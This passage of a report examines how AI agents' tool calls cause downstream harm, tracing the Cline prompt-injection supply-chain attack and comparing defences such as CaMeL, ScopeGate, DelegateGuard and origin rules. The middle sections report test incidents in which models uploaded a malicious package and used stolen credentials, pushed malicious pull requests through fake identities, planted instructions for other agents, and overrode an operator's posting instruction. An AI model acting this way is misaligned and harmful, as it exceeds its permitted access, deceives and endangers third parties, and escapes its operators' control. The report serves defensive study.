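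Most of the evidence about the real attacker comes from Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Bargury searched a public archive of GitHub events with the help of an AI tool. He found that on January 28, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation opened an issue in Cline's repository, with an instruction to install a package in the title. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

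| Step | Khan's test | Evidence about the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title leads the agent to install a package | Worked in every attempt on the mirror | The archived issue of January 28 |
| The package's script runs | Worked on the mirror | A saved version of the package, which fetched a second script that is now deleted |
| The script alters the cache | Described only | Unusual failures in the nightly release runs from January 31 to February 3 |
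| The release workflow's credentials leak | Described only | The anonymous email of February 10 and the later use of the npm token |
| Someone publishes an unauthorized version | Described only | Cline's confirmation |

Accounts differ on whether this evidence settles how the attacker got the token. The Hacker News (2026) describes Khan's chain and states that "this is exactly what happened". Bargury attributes the theft with "high confidence" to the account behind the January issue. But SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Rizwan explains what an attacker "could" do but does not say how this attacker got the token.

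The injection route is by far the most likely explanation, since the issue, the failed runs, the email and the release occurred in the order this route would produce. Khan also recognized a trace in the failed runs that his own published cache tool leaves. However, the failed runs suggest only that someone had tampered with the cache. None of the three, Rizwan, Khan or Bargury, published a log showing Cline's agent running the attacker's command or the token leaving the release workflow.

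The vulnerable workflow no longer existed eight days after Khan's disclosure, so an attacker who used it must have stolen the token earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives the common but mistaken summary that an unknown actor exploited the flaw on that eighth day. The January issue came 12 days before the disclosure. Bargury thinks the attacker copied the method from Khan's test repository, which had been public since early January.

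### Downloads and effects on users

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous version only in its version number and one added install script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on the user's computer. Rizwan reports that nobody accessed user data. Cline checked every version published since December 21 and found no other unauthorized release.

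Likhith reports about 4,000 downloads, while Rizwan gives no figure. Others soon reported the number as a count of compromised machines, as in the headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which introduces another site's article. Downloads can outnumber compromised machines because a build server may install the same package many times a day, and security companies download new releases to inspect them.

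Cline normally had around 90,000 npm downloads a week, according to a report from the security company Socket in the AI Incident Database. At an even rate, that is about 4,300 in eight hours, so the 4,000 downloads were roughly normal for that length of time. The number of people who ended up with OpenClaw is unknown, but there were some. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft's threat intelligence team observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

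Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service through which an attacker could control the computer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that he considered the impact low because the installation did not set up or start this service. Plate's assessment fits the published script better, since the script contained only an install command. The same script could have installed a program that steals passwords. The editor extension could have caused even more damage because it had more than five million installs and could update automatically, but Cline had replaced its marketplace tokens in time.

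### A package published during a test

Anthropic found a case that ended similarly but involved no outside attacker. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for unintended internet access. It published its findings on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

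In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A document in the simulated network contained instructions for a fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the real public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it.

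The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package's code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and Mythos 5 used them to get into further systems.

A tool call directly caused the upload. The 15 executions resulted from the upload, but they also depended on rules that strangers had set for their own computers. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it published the package.

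In most of the earlier cases, the agent received no information about the downstream effects of its calls. Mythos 5 did receive data from the computers that had installed its package, but it mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that claim about the models' beliefs, which had relied on what they wrote in their reasoning. It reran Mythos 5 from several points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased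 reasoning and recklessness. The assessment also reports that Mythos 5 published three versions of the package and reached a database belonging to the security company.

### A public pull request

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a much milder case. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun. This is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significantly better schedule for lowering the learning rate during training.

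OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions ask participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed them, opening pull request 287 in the public repository.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it. The next six record submissions that OpenAI lists, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, all cite it. One of them came from another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude read the pull request, used the method and credited its source.

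The downstream effects spread through people and another company's agent, with no workflow involved. The other contestants benefited, and the only harm seems to have been that OpenAI lost control over when to publish a result. The case still shows how little an agent's operator can undo, since closing a pull request neither removes it from the page nor makes people who have read it forget it.

### The AI Security Institute's 122 runs

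In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had seven models attack two simulated networks to compare the networks. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

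AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious series of incidents, the agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used several fake identities to urge the maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their coding tools to run its code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

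AISI found no real-world harm, though it mentions limited effects in contained circumstances. In the probability chain, the agent attempted the call and GitHub executed it, but the harmful event did not follow because a person rejected the pull request. If the project had automatically merged contributions that passed their tests, the pull request might have reached its users. AISI says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

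Some of the effects influenced later test runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left there. Agents in later runs found and used them. Resetting the virtual machine between runs removes everything the agent changed on it, but not what the agent posted on a public website.

AISI is uncertain whether the agents understood that these people were real, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within its limits. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

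### Causes other than injection

Prompt injection affects only the first of the three factors in the probability chain, the chance that an agent attempts an unwanted call. A model may also attempt one because of a badly specified task, a mistaken belief about its surroundings or an instruction it has lost track of. The consequences of the call don't depend on why the model made it. For example, a package's install script runs whether a thief published the package with a stolen token or a model published it during an exercise. The evidence from the test runs therefore also applies to manipulated agents, and the Cline case shows what a model's mistake could cause in a repository with similar workflows.

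The OpenAI case is borderline between prompt injection and error. The agent followed a third party's text over the operator's conflicting instruction, as in a prompt injection. But the contest's organizers had written their instructions openly for every participant and were not trying to manipulate anyone, so a filter for malicious text would have found nothing.

An agent that pursues a goal can also exploit the downstream effects of its own calls, as Mythos 5 did with the scanner's credentials. In the Cline case, the agent's run had ended long before whoever held the token published the new version. Each of the two causes can also contribute to the other. AISI reports that its test agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to find them. Nobody had injected anything into that agent, but the instructions it planted could have steered someone else's agent.

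### Limits of incident reports

Incident reports usually don't include the number of times nothing went wrong. Cline's agent ran for seven weeks, but Rizwan doesn't say how many issues it sorted in that time. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks its model completed without breaking an instruction.

Anthropic's three July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action, or about 21%. These rates measure different things, though the second is thousands of times higher. Anthropic's figure covers many models and tasks and counts only break-ins at real organizations, whereas AISI tested Mythos 5 with open internet access and also counted less serious actions. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

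Neither rate applies to an ordinary agent that sorts issues or summarizes articles, because the tested models were told to break into computers and ran without the filters that protect the public versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behaviour, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles and testers run them many thousands of times. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

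Most of the facts come from the organizations responsible, and some of their first statements were wrong. Cline wrongly said on February 11 that it had revoked all its old tokens, and Anthropic later withdrew its July explanation. To their credit, both published the corrections themselves. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. For example, Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* repeats AISI's counts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to its transcripts and employees, and AISI also plans a review by METR.

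The known incidents are only the ones that somebody happened to detect. Bargury could reconstruct the January issue only because an archive had kept its original title. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, and in August it found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

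## Defences and what tests of them show

The Cline attack depended on a series of steps, so a defence at any one of them could have stopped it. A better-trained model might have ignored the instruction in the issue title. Software outside the model could have blocked the install command, and a separate cache would have kept the altered files out of the release workflow.

Training lowers the chance that an agent attempts an unwanted call, a check on the call lowers the chance that it executes, and a separate cache lowers the chance that it leads to harm if it does execute.

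### Training and filtering

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the model's refusals stop most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows about.

Developers can also put a filter in front of the model to sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary. OpenAI reports that these filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because detecting such an attack is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack from 2025 looked like a routine email about a company restructuring. It worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request.

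An adaptive attacker will generally find weaknesses that a fixed set of test attacks misses.

When training or filtering works, the agent never makes the unwanted call, so none of its downstream effects occur. But neither defence restricts a call that the user wants. If a user asks the agent to post a comment and the comment starts a deployment, a well-trained model will still post it.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the employee, so its software caps the refund for each customer. The remaining defences similarly limit what a manipulated agent can do.

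### Planning before reading

One way to protect an agent is to choose its actions before it reads anything a stranger wrote. According to Trail of Bits, CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this with two language models. If a user asks for an article to be summarized and the summary emailed to a colleague, CaMeL chooses those steps before the agent reads the article.

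1. A privileged model receives the user's request but not the article. It plans the steps: fetch the article, summarize it, and send the summary to Ana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It fetches the article and passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary. The interpreter attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may receive it.
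4. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies written in Python.
5. If the policies allow the transfer, the interpreter sends the email.

Text planted in the article can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities. Each tag describes a piece of data, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense names an object that the holder may use.

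Simpler designs apply the same separation. For the issue-sorting agent, a model without tools could read the issue and return one of five labels. An ordinary script would reject any other answer and apply the label to that issue. The script also has to set the issue number itself, which Google's example workflow failed to do. At worst, an attacker could then make the script apply the wrong one of the five labels.

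These designs don't suit tasks in which the text an agent reads determines its next step. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email. It also can't plan how to set up a software project without reading the project's instructions. Trail of Bits describes CaMeL as still in its research phase.

CaMeL's tags also lose their effect once the data leaves the interpreter. If Ana's mail server forwards every message to an outside assistant, it does so without checking the tags. Similarly, a label from a fixed list can start any workflow the maintainers have attached to it.

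David C's rule is that an agent's privileges should drop during a task to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A browser agent would start with the user's full access and lose access to the user's mail after reading a stranger's article. The issue sorter would lose its permission to add labels, but maintainers can avoid this by giving the model that reads the issue no privileges and letting only the script apply labels.

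### ScopeGate's checks on each call

Mellafe Zuvic found that three agent frameworks don't check argument values by default, and built a control called ScopeGate to check them. ScopeGate is ordinary software that runs between the model and the tools, and it refuses a call as soon as one check fails.

1. **Tool.** The operator's policy must list the tool.
2. **Argument values.** If the policy restricts an argument, such as an account number or a web address, the value must be on the approved list.
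3. **Money.** For payments and refunds, the amount a must be a finite number with 0 ≤ a ≤ c, where c is the ceiling in the policy.
4. **Repeat protection.** Where the policy requires it, the software around the agent must supply an idempotency key, a value that lets the receiving service recognize a repeated request.
5. **Default denial.** ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

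Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attacks, including altered account names, wrong data types and unusual amounts. In a separate test, the language model GLM-5.2 attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized attempts, nine malformed calls and two legitimate calls. ScopeGate allowed the two legitimate calls.

| Test | Errors | Upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval |
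|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks allowed | 0 of 48 | 7.4% |
| Adaptive attempts allowed | 0 of 29 | 11.7% |
| Legitimate calls refused | 0 of 10 | 27.8% |

The intervals assume random samples, but these samples were not random, so the intervals only illustrate how little such small tests can rule out. The figure for legitimate calls matters as much as the others, because an operator might switch off a control that refused one valid payment in five. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the control and the tests, and the payments were simulated.

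The fixed attacks revealed an error in an earlier version, which blocked a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Programs use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results. NaN never counts as greater than another number, so the payment went through. The current version allows a payment only if the amount is within the permitted range, so it refuses NaN.

ScopeGate checks each amount against the ceiling separately and keeps no running total. With a $100 ceiling, fifty $100 refunds to a verified account, $5,000 in total, could all pass if each had its own key. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such totals and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

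### An approved comment

Like any check on a call's arguments, ScopeGate could approve a harmless-looking comment that starts a deployment. The call passes every check because the comment tool and the repository are on the operator's lists, no money is involved, and the key is present.

An operator could restrict the tool to repositories whose workflows someone has reviewed, but each workflow would need another review whenever a maintainer changed it.

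A tool's code can also do more than its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes, as an example, a tool that writes a file and also sends usage data elsewhere. The paper's design uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to list the kinds of effects a tool can have. The agent's software compares this list with the user's policy before each call.

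The analysis can establish that a tool writes files, but often not which files, because the model supplies the path at run time. The tool's developer therefore has to wrap each such operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path. In preliminary experiments on one real tool server, the analysis correctly verified the sandboxes and found effects that had no sandbox.

Analysing a tool's code could close much of the gap left by inaccurate tool descriptions. For a comment tool, the analysis would reveal a network request to GitHub but not the deployment that the comment triggers, because the workflow file is in the repository rather than the tool's code.

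### DelegateGuard's results

DelegateGuard, designed by Tran-Truong and colleagues to let agents pass on only part of their authority, also checks actions outside the model. The researchers tested it by October 2026 on five office tasks, including sorting email, summarizing contracts and reviewing code. In the most realistic test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal.

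Private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84%) without the monitor and in nine (20%) with it. With the monitor, the agents also completed all 45 runs that did not include an attack.

The average covers five tasks with nine attacked runs each. DelegateGuard prevented every leak in four of the tasks, but in code review all nine runs leaked. The code reviewer has permission to post public comments, and a monitor that ignores content can't keep a secret out of them, as follows from the researchers' proof.

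Tran-Truong and colleagues also compared several controls using scripted agents.

| Control | Attacked runs with a leak | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| List of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any message containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

The filter prevented every leak but also blocked most legitimate work, since an agent that summarizes a confidential contract has to send confidential text to its user. On this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list of allowed destinations. In ten other attacks, an agent either continued after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list blocked none.

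The results depend on the permissions the operator grants at the start. When the researchers added one outside destination for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded. A wrong data label or a missing permission to send could instead cause the monitor to block all 45 legitimate transfers.

### Combinations of permitted calls

Tool calls that are acceptable one at a time can cause harm together. In an example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to set up a project by copying a configuration file that contains a private key from another project, and later asks it to publish everything on GitHub. The researchers observed Claude Haiku 4.5 publish a key this way with no attacker involved.

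Muruaga's design checks each call against what the agent has already done. Each session has a scope that lists the permitted resources, action types and data classes, along with pairs of actions that may not both occur in the session. If reading confidential data and sending data outside are such a pair, an agent that has read a confidential file can't email an outsider for the rest of the session.

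When an agent delegates a task, the software combines its scope with the scope for the sub-agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

Intersecting permissions and taking the union of prohibitions can never add a permission or remove a prohibition. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of calls contains a prohibited combination, if the operator has listed every such combination and the system admits one call at a time.

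To test the design, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. The test therefore measured only whether the call would execute, not how often an attacker could get the agent to make it. On AgentDojo, the success rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero in all four simulated applications.

A separate check that compares each action with the user's declared task reduced destructive calls from 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulative calls from 90.5% to 12.1%. Some attacks still succeed because a harmful call can use an action that the task requires.

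Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an injection, the protection lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 points in the other. The rule prohibits some pairs of actions that users legitimately want, such as reading a confidential contract and then emailing an outside lawyer.

The design also limits the total harm a session can do. The operator gives each resource a score between 0 and 1 for its "blast radius", and the software adds up the scores as the agent acts. An operator could give the comment tool a high score because comments start a deployment, but would have to update that score by hand when the workflows change.

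### Separate browser sessions and the origin rule

Trail of Bits recommends running an agent's tools in a separate browser session without the user's cookies, history or stored data. An instruction planted in a page could then no longer lead the agent to the user's mail. An attacker's login link would sign in only the separate session, which the user doesn't use.

A separate browser session makes a browser agent much less useful, because the agent can no longer work with sites where the user has logged in. Users could log in again inside the separate session when a task needs it, but that restores some of the risk. A separate session also doesn't stop the agent from sending out information from the conversation.

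The firm's more flexible proposal extends the same-origin policy to agents. The browser keeps a list of the origin of every page and attachment in the agent's context, and the length of the list determines which requests the agent may make.

| Origins in context | Example | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user asks a question in a new chat | Any site |
| One | The agent has opened a newspaper article | The newspaper's site only |
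| Two or more | The user has also attached a page from an employer's site | None |

When only the article is in context, a planted instruction can't make the agent open the user's mail or contact the attacker's server. If both pages are in context, the software can't determine which one influenced the model, so it blocks all requests.

The rule would make some ordinary tasks impossible, such as comparing prices, because an agent that had opened a product page at one shop couldn't open a page at another. Web search is especially hard to fit under the rule because its results come from many sites. Trail of Bits suggests allowing it only when the context contains no origins. If the results then count as several origins, the agent can't open any of them in the same session. The firm presents the rule as a proposal that needs further research, and reports no tests of it.

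An origin can also be very large. All repositories on GitHub's website share one origin, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue could still open a private repository and post its contents in a public comment. The comment could also start workflows, because the rule controls which site receives a request but not what the site does with it.

### OpenAI's link check

Before an agent automatically loads a web address, OpenAI's link check looks for that exact address in a record of addresses found on the public web. A separate program, a crawler, builds this record without access to any user's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the record, the agent can load it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

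Suppose a planted instruction tells an agent to add the user's email address to a link and open it. The crawler is very unlikely to have found that exact URL, because the agent first combined the attacker's text with the user's data in this conversation. The check therefore catches the leak even if the link goes through a redirect on a trusted site.

OpenAI says the check is meant only to keep an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. It doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that a site won't try to manipulate the user.

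The check also can't establish that opening a known page is harmless. The crawler's record shows that an address exists, but not what the server does when a particular visitor requests it. For example, a badly designed site might publish a link that deletes a logged-in visitor's record. The crawler isn't logged in, so it receives an error page and records the address. If an agent later opens the same address in the user's browser, the request includes the user's cookies and the site deletes the user's record. The Web Accelerator had the same problem with "delete this" links.

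OpenAI used the same mechanism, which it calls Safe Url, for pages that its Atlas browser opened. When Safe Url detects that information from a conversation would go to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI's two posts about Safe Url don't report how many leaks it catches or how often it interrupts legitimate work.

### Limits set by the receiving system

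The system that receives a tool call can limit the call's downstream effects. Willison (2024), citing the security researcher Johann Rehberger, reports that a program posting a link in Slack can include a setting in the message that turns off link previews. Slack's server then doesn't request the address, so a preview can't leak data contained in the address. A developer can hard-code this setting in the tool, where the model can't change it.

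On GitHub, the choice of token can similarly limit both an agent's calls and what those calls trigger. A label added with the automatic `GITHUB_TOKEN` generally starts no further workflows, and if the token's permissions cover only issues, a labelling job can't use it to push code.

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences on live GitHub workflows in which an agent reviews pull requests. They used nine attacks that worked without any defence, and five ordinary review tasks to measure how much the defences impaired normal reviews.

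| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Review tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't store the job's token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Take shell commands away from the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the downloaded copy | 3 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent give advice but not merge changes | 9 | 4 |
| No stored token, no shell commands and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
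| The same three measures, for trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

The change to token storage did not reduce the number of tasks completed, so the researchers recommend it for every repository that uses the standard download step. It leaves other credentials exposed, including Google's API key in one of the attacks.

Removing Markdown files blocks the attacks that work through instruction files, because the tested files were Markdown. It also stops the agent from reviewing documentation. Isbarov and colleagues warn that some agents load instructions from other formats, and that new versions may support more formats.

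The trusted-author rule blocked all nine attacks because they all came from outsiders. For an open-source project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions, the rule effectively switches off the service. It also wouldn't help against a harmful instruction file that a maintainer had already merged.

An agent without permission to merge changes can't put a flawed change into the project by itself. The table doesn't show this benefit because the test examined only the agent's own output. All nine attacks still counted as successes, since a misleading review or a leaked token was enough, whether or not anyone merged the code.

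Two attacks still worked when three measures were combined. In one, text in a pull request led the agent to approve a flawed change. The other ran up the owner's bill. The sample is small, and the researchers say the fractions describe only the selected attacks and tasks.

The tests did not cover separate caches or disabling install scripts. Separate caches would have interrupted the Cline attack. Disabling install scripts would have blocked the script in the attacker's package, but it probably would not have been enough by itself because Cline's agent could also run shell commands directly.

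### Approval by people

Isbarov and colleagues treat GitHub's approval step for outsiders' pull requests as a different way of running the service and report no success rate for it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never runs, so the attack has no effect. Once the maintainer approves, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

How well approval protects users depends on how carefully they decide, and a common objection is that people approve requests without reading them. Adam and colleagues write that permission prompts cause alert fatigue, and OpenAI writes that frequent warnings can train people to click through. Trail of Bits says users who have to review long documents may accept them blindly, which it calls "security theater". These are plausible expert judgements, but none of the three sources gives measurements of what users do.

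The cases described so far give mixed evidence about human review. GitHub's option to skip approval for Copilot's workflows suggests that some teams find the delay too long. Careful reading would not have helped in Guan's attack on Copilot, because the instructions were hidden. But in the AI Security Institute's tests, a maintainer refused a malicious pull request. The maintainer had the actual code to review and a clear reason to care about the result.

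The content of a confirmation prompt probably matters as much as the number of prompts. A user who sees only "Post this comment?" has no reason to expect a deployment. A better prompt would be "Post this comment? This will notify 40 people and start two workflows, one of which publishes to the production server." Software could get some of these details from the repository's workflow files.

OpenAI's confirmation applies part of this idea by showing the user the information that would leave the conversation. Adam and colleagues point out that many prompts instead show something like a shell command and rely on the user to understand its consequences. Showing prompts only for calls with serious external effects would also make them less frequent, which should reduce the fatigue.

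### The two running examples

A repository's maintainers control both the issue-sorting agent and the workflows that react to it, so they can add defences to both. Someone using a browser agent can choose the product and its settings, but depends on each website's owner to limit what the site does with a request.

| Where the defence acts | Browser agent that summarizes an article | Issue-sorting agent | Limit on downstream effects |
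|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | The model may ignore an instruction in a comment | The model may ignore an instruction in the title | Only by preventing the call |
| Between content and action | The model that reads the article has no tools, so planted text can distort only the summary | The model that reads the issue can only choose from a list of labels | Fewer calls can start a chain, but each can still trigger anything attached to it |
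| At the call | The policy allows reading pages and refuses messages and purchases | The policy allows listed labels on the current issue | None once the policy allows the call |
| In the browser | A separate session has no access to the user's mail or bank | Little effect if the agent works through GitHub's tools instead of a browser | Requests no longer carry the user's logins, but sites can still react to them |
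| At the receiving system | A bank can ask the user to confirm the recipient and amount of a payment | The automatic token keeps labels from starting workflows, and the release workflow has its own cache | Direct, for the effects that the system's owner has anticipated |
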